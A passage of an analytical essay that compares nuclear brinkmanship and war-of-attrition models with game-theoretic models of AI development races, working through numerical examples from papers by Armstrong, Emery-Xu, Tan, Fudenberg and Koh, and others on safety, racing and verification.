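| Cost of the bold action | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Expected payoff from the cautious action | −0.085 | 0.275 |
| Expected payoff from the bold action | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The less resolute state acts boldly, while the more resolute one acts cautiously. The cautious action places little burden on the more resolute state. For the less resolute state, it is almost as burdensome as the bold action, so that state chooses the bold action, which achieves more. If neither action were burdensome, both states would act boldly.

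Kenkel and Schram's general condition compares two differences between the states. Apart from the risk of war, the more resolute state loses an extra 0.30 by moving from the cautious action to the bold one, while the less resolute state loses an extra 0.05. This difference of 0.25 favours caution by the more resolute state. The move also raises the risk of war by 15 percentage points, and the more resolute state would lose 0.2 less in a war than the other state would. That advantage is worth only 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, so it doesn't outweigh the 0.25.

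Whether resolute states find caution easier is an empirical question. Kenkel and Schram note that good communications or reliable bombers would help a country in both nuclear and conventional war. North Korea, by contrast, may be willing to run nuclear risks but has little capacity for effective conventional operations. A country may therefore take a large risk because it lacks an easier, safer alternative, and its opponent would be wrong to read the risk as proof of resolve.

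### Danger from intensity and danger from duration

In Powell's model, the challenger limits how much power it uses because more intense conflict is more dangerous, whereas in Schram's, the defender may use overwhelming force because a longer war is more dangerous. Risk that arises as a by-product of military effort can therefore restrain a state or embolden it, depending on whether greater force raises the hazard rate faster than it shortens the contest.

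Suppose a war ends conventionally at a rate of 4 a year and has a nuclear hazard rate of 1 a year, so the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. Now suppose one side doubles its effort, and this doubles the rate at which the war ends conventionally.

| Hazard rate after the effort doubles | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 11% |
| 2 (doubled) | 20% |
| 4 (quadrupled) | 33% |

Suppose extra effort halves the length of a war. If the hazard rate doesn't change, the war becomes safer as well as shorter. If the hazard rate doubles, the total risk stays the same. If it quadruples, the total risk rises, and even a side that is sure to win has a reason to hold back. This calculation assumes that the danger stops when the contest ends, which isn't obvious for AI.

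It also assumes that the other side doesn't respond. In Schram's model, an army shortens a war by being much stronger than its opponent, and both armies can't do that at once. If both double their forces hoping to shorten the war, the balance stays even and the war is no shorter. If the larger forces also double the hazard rate, the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 33 per cent.

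## AI race models since 2016: disaster as a cost of speed

The disaster that AI developers fear would come from the finished system, so they can't count on a quick win to reduce the danger, as it can in a war. Models of AI races therefore usually attribute the danger to the work developers skip to finish first, such as testing and research on control.

Such a model's similarity to brinkmanship depends on what produces the risk, who bears it, and whether one player gains when the other becomes more afraid. In Schelling's example of brinkmanship, a climber steps down the slope only because a frightened partner will give way.

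### Safety given up for speed

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes the model's rules. Each team has a given capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. What remains is its performance, and the team with the highest performance wins outright. Only the winner's safety level, *s*, affects the risk of disaster. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

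The racing teams create the risk of disaster by cutting corners on safety, and everybody bears it. It is a by-product risk, because any team would choose full safety if that didn't reduce its performance.

The model also includes a measure of how much a team minds losing, called enmity (*η*). On a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − *η*. With the stakes of the running example (W = 1, L = 1, C = 19), losing is worth 0.9 on this scale, so *η* is 0.1. Enmity equals the critical risk, since both are given by (W + L)/(W + C), so a team with high enmity in a race model corresponds to a player with high resolve in a crisis model.

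Suppose both teams know that one leads by *g* in capability. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the weaker team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *g*. Overtaking is then worth just under *s* − *g* to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *η*)*s*. The weaker team overtakes if *s* is greater than *g*/*η*, so *g*/*η* is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken.

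With *η* at 0.1, a leader who is 0.1 ahead can maintain full safety. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent at a gap of 0.05, 90 per cent at 0.01, and 100 per cent in a dead heat. The teams go far beyond their critical risk of 10 per cent because each small cut in safety adds only a little danger but wins the whole prize.

If the weaker team becomes more afraid, so that its loss from disaster is 39 instead of 19, its enmity falls to 0.05, and a leader who is 0.05 ahead can maintain full safety instead of half. Both teams gain from this greater fear, including the weaker team, because it now loses the race safely instead of facing an even chance of disaster.

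### What racers know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors found that if enmity is high enough, a race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capability. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1. Teams that don't know even their own capability choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If every team's capability is public, the average chance of disaster is at least 67 per cent, because many pairs of teams discover that they are close in capability.

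Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) objected that the finding rests on two extreme assumptions: that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, they relaxed both for two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. In their model, a lead in performance makes victory more likely but not certain, and the size of the advantage depends on *m*, the decisiveness of the race.

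When two states are equally capable and know it, each gains ½ per unit from a small increase in its safety, because each wins half the time. Each also loses (*m*/4)*ηs* per unit, which is the lost chance of winning multiplied by the advantage of winning over losing. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*mη*). If that value exceeds 1, the states choose full safety.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.05 | Safety level each state chooses | Chance of disaster |
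|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73% | 1 | 0% |
| 40 | 88% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.2 | 80% |

More decisive races are usually more dangerous in the full model too. States that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. They also find that the danger increases with how much the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster, partly because each side then leaves some of the safety work to the other.

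Not knowing how far a rival has progressed can also be harmful. Albert Einstein wrote after World War II that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

Fear of disaster has much the same effect in this model as in the earlier one. At a decisiveness of 40, if your rival's loss from disaster rises from 19 to 39, you win 59 per cent of races instead of 50, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 32 per cent. You would therefore want your rival to fear the technology more.

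In this model, acting recklessly makes the rival more reckless too, whereas in chicken the same show of determination would make it swerve. If you cut your safety from 0.5 to 0.4, the rival's best response is to cut its own to about 0.41, because your system is now more likely to win and losing to it would be worse for the rival.

### Laggards who can still win

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states over time. Both gradually learn more about a technology, and the one behind may catch up. In each period a state can wait, build a version it understands well, or build a more powerful version that it understands less. Building the more powerful version improves a state's odds of finishing first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

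Their examples include President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew this raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war. He kept the decision secret, so he can't have meant the added risk to frighten the Soviet Union. The risk was a by-product of wanting to stop an invasion quickly.

In this model, the danger comes mainly from a hostile laggard who is close enough to win, but only by cutting corners. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner near the end of a race. Someone far behind gives up, and someone level with the leader has a fair chance without cheating, but a runner slightly behind may see no other way to win. A race can therefore become safer when the laggard catches up, whereas in the 2016 model a race is most dangerous when the racers are level. A policy of helping a rival catch up could thus reduce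 the danger under one model and increase it under the other, and neither model is supported by evidence from real races that would show which is right.

Making a technology safer can also increase the total risk of disaster. Suppose a cautious version gives you a 50 per cent chance of winning with no danger, while a powerful one gives you a 90 per cent chance if it doesn't cause a disaster. With the same stakes as before, and a rival who doesn't respond, the powerful version is worth using only if its risk is below about 4 per cent. At 5 per cent, you choose the cautious version. If researchers reduce the risk to 3 per cent, you switch to the powerful one, and the total risk rises from zero to 3 per cent.

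Greater enmity changes this. If the harm from losing is 3 instead of 1, you would use the powerful version at any risk up to about 8 per cent. You would already be using it at 5 per cent, so the same research now makes everyone safer. This agrees with the general result in Stafford and colleagues' model that safety research is more likely to reduce total risk when the rivals are bitter.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

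Other researchers have modelled how the number of racers affects the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of disaster but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they shift it towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

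Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that reaches it, yet all of them keep racing. Let *d* be the chance that AGI causes a disaster once built. A firm that reaches AGI first expects a payoff of (1 − *d*)W − *d*C. If a rival reaches it first with the same *d*, the firm expects −(1 − *d*)L − *d*C. The first payoff is negative once *d* exceeds W/(W + C), which is 5 per cent in the running example, but it is always larger than the second, by (1 − *d*)(W + L).

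To illustrate where the critical number comes from, suppose each additional firm adds 2 percentage points to *d*. In the model itself, the increase follows from the firms' choices.

| Number of firms | Chance that AGI causes disaster | Value of reaching AGI yourself | Value if a rival reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.20 | −1.72 |
| 3 | 6% | −0.20 | −2.08 |
| 5 | 10% | −1.00 | −2.80 |
| 10 | 20% | −3.00 | −4.60 |

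With three or more firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI if that gave everyone a payoff of 0, but each still prefers building it to letting a rival do so. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and safety. Above the critical number, the effect on safety reverses. Limiting computing power might therefore help in an industry with many firms but do harm in one with few.

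In this model, a firm can gain by convincingly promising to go slower and spend more on safety, because its rivals should then slow down as well. Firms also have a selfish reason to support regulation, since common rules relieve them of the pressure to keep up.

However, more competitors may not mean more danger. An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), assumes that the player with the fewest restrictions sets the risk for everyone. A more careful player loses ground without making anybody safer, so all players choose the same level of restrictions, and the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can last. The danger can then be greatest with two competitors, because in a larger field a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to change the winner. In this model, greater fear reduces the danger only if the most reckless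 player feels it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why labs go too fast. Each lab wants to finish first, and each ignores the loss that its speed may inflict on the others. In a calibrated example, three competing labs complete the final period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent.

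The contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove these causes. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent. The inputs are unmeasured values from a published scenario, so the example shows how the two motives interact but not how dangerous the real race is. In the example, when only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a common rule.

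### How a shared loss cancels

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players competing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes the prize, and a failure ruins both. Tan argues that the size of the disaster has no effect on when a player deploys. He first circulated the argument in December 2025.

Let *V* be the value of AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of disaster and *I* the cost of deployment. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

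Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

A player is indifferent between the two roles when

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = −(1 − *π*)*D*.

Adding (1 − *π*)*D* to both sides cancels the disaster term and leaves *πV* = *I*. Each player therefore wants to deploy first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, no matter how large *D* is.

The disaster still determines whether deployment is worth anything, because the leader's payoff is above zero only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, because players there rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

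If *V* is 1, *π* is 0.9, *I* is 0.5 and *D* is 19, the thresholds are 0.56 and 2.67. *V* lies between them, so the players are in the suicide region. Leading is worth −1.5 and following −1.9. If *D* doubles to 38, the payoffs fall to −3.4 and −3.8, but leading is still better by 0.4. The upper threshold rises to 4.78, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without making anyone hold back.

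The algebra is correct, but the cancellation depends on the assumption that a follower gains no safety by waiting. In Tan's own formula for safety, *π* rises with research time, but Tan compares leading and following at the same moment, when the rival's system is exactly as dangerous as yours would have been.

If your restraint made the eventual system safer, *D* would again affect your choice, and a worse disaster would encourage restraint. Suppose, in the example, that waiting raises the chance of a safe outcome from 90 to 93 per cent, perhaps because your rival feels less hurried. Following is then worth −1.33, which is better than −1.5. Any improvement of more than 2.1 percentage points is enough, and doubling *D* to 38 halves the required improvement.

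Tan considers one departure from equal safety, in which a player believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. The advantage of leading then grows by *D*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>), which he calls the saviour premium. For a player who puts its own chance of success at 92 per cent and its rival's at 90, the premium is 0.38, nearly as large as the 0.42 it would gain from leading without it. When both players believe they are the safer one, both hurry more as the disaster gets worse. The premium is negative for a player who thinks the rival is safer, which reduces that player's advantage from leading, but Tan doesn't develop this more hopeful case.

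Tan contrasts his race with a nuclear standoff, where a state that refrains from a first strike survives. The state's payoff from waiting contains no disaster term to cancel the one in its payoff from attacking, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive. Schelling's players aren't choosing whether to start a war, but they too can escape the danger by yielding, whereas yielding in Tan's race leaves the danger unchanged. Tan's result therefore only superficially resembles the neutrality of escalation, because in that model players offset a faster-growing danger by yielding sooner.

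If *D* drops out of both players' decisions, neither gains when the other becomes more afraid. Tan concludes that even a serious AI accident would not slow the race, but this conclusion follows only if the accident left everyone's estimate of *π* unchanged.

### When rivals can see each other stop

Unlike a player who waits in Tan's model, a firm in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can influence what its rival does next. Each of the two firms advances its technology until it stops for good, and earns more the further it is ahead. Pushing the frontier forward creates the danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

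If another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent and carries a 1 per cent hazard of disaster, the firm continues regardless of what its rival does. Once the hazard exceeds the proportional gain in profits, the firm prefers to stop, provided that its rival stops too. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, both stop by this point, because whichever stops first knows that the other will see it and want to stop too.

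If news that a firm has stopped travels slowly, each firm wants to stop second and keep the more advanced technology. The race then becomes a war of attrition like those modeled in the 1980s. A firm benefits from its rival's fear, because a frightened rival will stop once the firm does, or may even stop first. Trust matters as much as the speed of information. If each firm thinks the other is too likely never to stop, both keep racing until disaster strikes.

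*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development as often as they like while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster can strike only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Suppose two equally advanced firms would each increase their profits by 10 per cent a year by racing and by 5 per cent a year by keeping pace with safety research. If racing also brings a constant hazard of disaster, both firms do better by keeping pace once that hazard exceeds 5 per cent a year.

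Firms don't always reach the better outcome. Only racing can last when the hazard is low, either racing or pacing can last when it is moderate, and only pacing can last when it is high. More danger therefore encourages restraint, contrary to Tan. A firm that pauses can benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster, and the prospect of both racing later can keep both slow now. But if firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

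The disagreement with Tan is mostly about what waiting can achieve. His account fits a final moment when a rival is about to deploy and nothing you do will delay it. Fudenberg and Koh's models fit the longer period before that, if labs can see what their rivals are doing and have a reasonable idea of the danger.

### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that racers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race for money. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company competing against one other company.

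In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency. Players saw each other's last move, earnings and progress.

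A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 per cent, someone who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds would face a 30 per cent risk.

As in the 2016 model, a player could win the whole prize by cutting safety slightly. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would tie and get 59 each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the race and have an expected payoff of about 99, even in the group with the highest maximum risk.

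Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, would explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its choices after the first round didn't differ significantly from those of the other groups either.

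They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

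An incentivised game like this can show whether people respond to a rival's conduct when their own money depends on it, but not how a company's board would weigh a catastrophe. The paper also reports other limits. The researchers found the main patterns after their predictions had failed, and each round's choices depend on all the earlier rounds, so the copying may not be simple cause and effect. The experiment also had no group without a competitor, so it can't show how much Unsafe play the race itself produced.

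The experiment is limited as a comparison with brinkmanship mainly because a setback hit only the player who had cut corners. Players therefore had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness except that it might help the rival win. They copied their rivals, as the race models predict, but the experiment did not test whether people would copy a rival whose Unsafe choices could ruin them both.

### Nothing to offer and nothing to demand

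Players in these models choose how fast to go, how careful to be and when to deploy or stop, but they can't make demands. No lab can threaten to keep raising the danger until another leaves the market, or offer to leave in return for something. The prospect of renewed racing in Fudenberg and Koh's second model comes closest to a threat, but the firms use it to keep each other slow rather than to win.

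Tan considers guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. If that share were large enough, neither player would need to deploy too early. With the numbers used above, a share of about 44 per cent would delay deployment until it benefits the players jointly. He imagines that a treaty or a clause fixes this share in advance, and the players don't bargain over it.

Leaving bargaining out of a model matters most when the danger is high, because the racers then have much to gain from a deal. With the stakes from the running example and a 10 per cent chance of disaster, two evenly matched racers each have an expected payoff of −1.9. If one withdrew and the other used the extra time to remove the danger, the one who withdrew would get −1, which is better than racing even without compensation. If the winner also paid the other racer 1, both would end up with 0.

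Such a deal works only if withdrawal makes the remaining developer safe. If that developer would still race against somebody else, or would build the same flawed system, the one that withdrew would give up the prize and still face the risk of disaster.

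## When the nuclear models fit an AI race and when they fail

Whether an AI race resembles a nuclear crisis depends largely on how much danger disappears when one side stops. When Khrushchev gave way in October 1962, nearly all of the danger ended for both countries. A company that drops out of an AI race leaves its rival free to finish, and a flaw in the rival's system can still ruin them both. If a company can't escape the danger by dropping out, fear of that danger gives it no reason to do so.

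How much danger ends when one competitor drops out depends on where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the leading firm's technology can cause the disaster, so a laggard that drops out removes none of the danger directly. It may reduce the danger indirectly if the leader was hurrying to stay ahead and now slows down. Other dangers of a race are closer to those of a nuclear crisis. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the risks, in which a state attacks a rival to keep it from getting AGI. A state that fears such an attack could end most of that danger by visibly stopping its work on AGI.

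### One race worked three ways

Suppose two evenly matched developers each decide whether to race or hold back. Holding back means developing AI carefully, which carries no risk. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 80 per cent of the time. The stakes are W = 1, L = 1 and C = 19, as before.

Without any risk of disaster, a player who races alone has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and its careful rival has −0.6. If both race or both hold back, each has an expected payoff of 0. When racing brings a chance of disaster *d*, these payoffs are multiplied by 1 − *d*, and each player's expected payoff also falls by 19*d*.

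In a common-flaw race, one racer creates as much danger as two, perhaps because both would rush out the same faulty design. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5 per cent whether one developer races or both do. A lone racer then expects 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 19 = −0.38, so holding back, which brings 0, is better against a careful rival. Against a racing rival, holding back brings −0.95 × 0.6 − 0.95 = −1.52, while racing brings −0.95. Each developer does best by matching the other, so this is a stag hunt. Holding back is the better choice only if a developer thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to hold back too. If the chance of disaster rises to 10 per cent, that threshold falls to about 28 per cent.

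In a separate-dangers race, each racer builds a different system that can go wrong on its own, so two racers create twice the risk of one. At 4 per cent each, a lone racer expects 0.96 × 0.6 − 0.76 = −0.18, which is worse than the 0 it would get by holding back. If its rival races, a developer expects −1.34 from holding back and −1.52 from racing. Neither developer therefore races, whatever it expects the other to do. Below about 3.1 per cent each, both race, again whatever they expect.

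In a mutual-pressure race, a lone racer has time to test its system, but two racers push each other into skipping the tests. The chance of disaster is 1 per cent with one racer and 10 per cent with two. A side that races alone expects 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.19 = 0.40, and a side that holds back while the other races expects −0.594 − 0.19 = −0.78. If both race, each expects −1.9, so the payoffs have the same ranking as in chicken.

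| Your choice, then your rival's | Common flaw, 5% | Separate dangers, 4% each | Separate dangers, 2% each | Mutual pressure, 1% or 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back, hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race, hold back | −0.38 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Hold back, race | −1.52 | −1.34 | −0.97 | −0.78 |
| Race, race | −0.95 | −1.52 | −0.76 | −1.90 |

In all these cases, racing instead of holding back raises your chance of winning by 30 percentage points, whatever your rival does. Winning is worth 2 more than losing, so this raises your expected payoff by about 0.6. A disaster lowers your payoff by between 19 and 20, so racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 3 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

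| | A second racer adds less than about 3 points | A second racer adds more than about 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| **A lone racer creates less than about 3 points** | Prisoner's dilemma: both race | Chicken: one races and the other yields |
| **A lone racer creates more than about 3 points** | Stag hunt: both race or neither does | Neither races |

A nuclear crisis is a game of chicken. Once one side yields, the other can stand firm with almost no danger, so nearly all of the risk comes from both standing firm. An AI race is a game of chicken only if a developer racing alone would be fairly safe and a competitor would make the race much more dangerous. Nobody has measured how safe a lone racer would be or how much danger a competitor would add. If many developers were close behind the leader, one developer's withdrawal would probably change little. Withdrawal would matter most in a race between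 two developers, if the one still racing wanted to be careful.

Visible commitment has very different effects in these races. Suppose you sign contracts that prevent you from slowing down, and your rival sees this. In the mutual-pressure race, the rival holds back and you get 0.40, as a successful brinkman would. In the common-flaw race, the rival races too, and you both get −0.95 when you might have had 0. With separate dangers of 4 per cent each, the rival holds back, but you get −0.18 and would have done better without the contracts.

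The danger in a mutual-pressure race starts as a by-product of speed, but a developer may come to have a reason to keep it, even if it never meant to frighten anyone. If somebody offered to remove the danger for free, two developers who were both racing would accept, but a developer who expected its rival to yield would refuse. Without the danger, the rival would race too, and the developer's expected payoff would fall from 0.40 to 0.

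### The dispute over which game it is

People who favour racing to AGI tend to see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent that view by giving a country a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. They reject this view, arguing that racing raises the chance of catastrophe far more than its advocates admit and that the winner might not be able to dominate everybody else. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence what its opponent does.

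At RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when each view is right. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A careful country facing an accelerating one wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

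(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and otherwise a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating against a careful rival. With the stakes used here it is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the game changes when the chance of disaster reaches 0.6/19, or about 3.2 per cent. (The figure for the common-flaw race is 3.1 per cent because disaster there also destroys the prize.)

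Abraham and colleagues also considered chicken but set it aside, because in their model it could arise only if the careful country were more likely to win. That condition follows from treating *c* as fixed. In the mutual-pressure race, a second racer makes disaster more likely, so the payoffs are those of chicken even though the careful side usually loses. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

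Their other model has many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Countries can agree to develop carefully and to accelerate permanently if either one cheats. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and that the two approaches are equally beneficial until then. Cheating then improves a country's odds for only one round before the other responds, so the gain is 0.06 instead of 0.6. Restraint can last whenever the chance of disaster is above about 0.3 per cent. The threat of a future race deters cheating less when AGI is likely to arrive sooner, so that threshold rises to 1.6 per cent if AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and to the original 3.2 per cent if it is sure to arrive in the next one.

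Repetition doesn't help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China both choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding repeated rounds made the rivalry worse, as did adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root included existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

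The case for a stag hunt is that these risks are already large enough to make the race one. Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, argued that the race is a problem of trust. Roussel and colleagues quantified the argument with a model in which a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful winner has none. They value a safe win at 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss at 0.

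When the two states are evenly matched and the technology is fairly predictable, the formulas give a lone racer an 82 per cent chance of winning. Both states race if the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the outcome is harder to predict, so that a lone racer wins only 68 per cent of the time, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

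The running example scores 9 on this scale, just inside the range where both states pause. A state that pauses while the other races still wins 18 per cent of the time, with a safe system, so pausing removes only 18 per cent of the danger. Even that reduction is worth having if the disaster is bad enough.

A large lead produces another result, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose one state would win 95 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and the loss from catastrophe is 2. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent.

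Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert statements and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023 as evidence that governments increasingly fear catastrophe. But a government can found an institute without sacrificing much, so the institutes are weak evidence of how much power it would give up to avoid a disaster. Company leaders have spoken more directly. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. A player in a stag hunt would have these preferences, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma might claim to have them too, because it would also gain if its rivals stopped.

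Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, when countries can still choose whether to cooperate. Once the race is under way, he argues, the opponent accelerates by default and this is no longer something to deter, and a country that waits faces domination or ruin.

This objection is weaker than it sounds. In a stag hunt, too, the best response to a rival who is certain to race is to race, so Tan and his opponents can agree about the payoffs and disagree only about whether the rival can still change course. Even if the rival is certain to race, Tan's conclusion also requires the assumption that waiting makes nobody safer, which let him cancel the loss from disaster. With separate dangers of 4 per cent each, or under mutual pressure, holding back is better even against a rival that nothing can stop.

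### When safer technology makes things worse

In a war of attrition, halving the hazard rate leaves the chance of disaster unchanged, because both players hold out twice as long. Racers can respond to a lower hazard rate so strongly that the chance of disaster goes up.

In the separate-dangers race, if each developer would add a 4 per cent risk of disaster by racing, neither races and there is no risk. If researchers then halve the danger to 2 per cent each, racing becomes worthwhile whatever the rival does, so both developers race. The total risk rises from 0 to 4 per cent, and each developer's expected payoff falls from 0 to −0.76.

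| Risk each racer would create | What the developers do | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Both hold back | 0 |
| 4% | Both hold back | 0 |
| 3% | Both race | 6% |
| 2% | Both race | 4% |
| 1% | Both race | 2% |

Safety research does harm here only when it lowers the risk past the threshold at which the developers start racing. If they are already racing at a risk of 3 per cent each, halving that risk halves the total.

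Under mutual pressure, the effect of halving both figures depends on whether the developers know who will yield. If one of them always yields, the chance of disaster falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent. If neither knows who will yield, each races with some probability, as in the random equilibrium of chicken. Halving the figures raises that probability from 27 to 66 per cent and the chance of disaster from 1.1 to 2.4 per cent.

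The research in these examples makes racing less dangerous, but research can also make careful work faster. Suppose better testing methods reduce a lone racer's chance of beating a careful rival from 80 to 65 per cent. The threshold then falls from 3.1 to 1.6 per cent, so two developers who each added a 2 per cent risk by racing would both hold back, and the total risk would drop from 4 per cent to zero.

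In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion for firms that can keep pace with safety research. Suppose again that two level firms could raise their profits by 10 per cent a year by racing. If safety research advances at half their top speed, restraint needs a hazard above 5 per cent a year. If it advances at 80 per cent of top speed, keeping pace raises profits by 8 per cent a year, and a hazard of 2 per cent is enough. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, which alone would encourage it, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the smaller sacrifice from keeping pace outweighs this effect.

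### Seeing a rival speed up or stop

Brinkmanship requires that the other side see the danger and that the brinkman be able to see it back down. In 1962 American aircraft could photograph the missile sites in Cuba. An AI developer that pauses still has its researchers, code and computers, and can start again without telling anyone. Outsiders mostly see the models it releases, which may lag behind the ones it uses internally.

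Abraham and colleagues stress that cooperation depends on countries being able to verify each other's commitments. The effect of verification depends on the game. In a stag hunt, it is nearly enough, because you want to hold back once you can see that your rival is doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, you would race even against a careful rival, so inspections help only if cheating has consequences. In chicken, proof that your rival has stopped gives you a reason to race. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that something similar could happen if the second-placed firm's technology also adds to the danger. The first firm to stop would make racing safer for the other and might embolden it.

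How long a firm can hide its progress also matters. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 15 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 5 per cent, that safety research moves at half that speed, and that firms discount future profits by 15 per cent a year. The formulas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* then give these limits.

| Hazard per year while racing | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that still allows restraint |
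|---|---|
| Below 5% | None: restraint fails even without a delay |
| 5.2% | 10 months |
| 6% | 4.9 years |
| Above 7.5% | Any delay |

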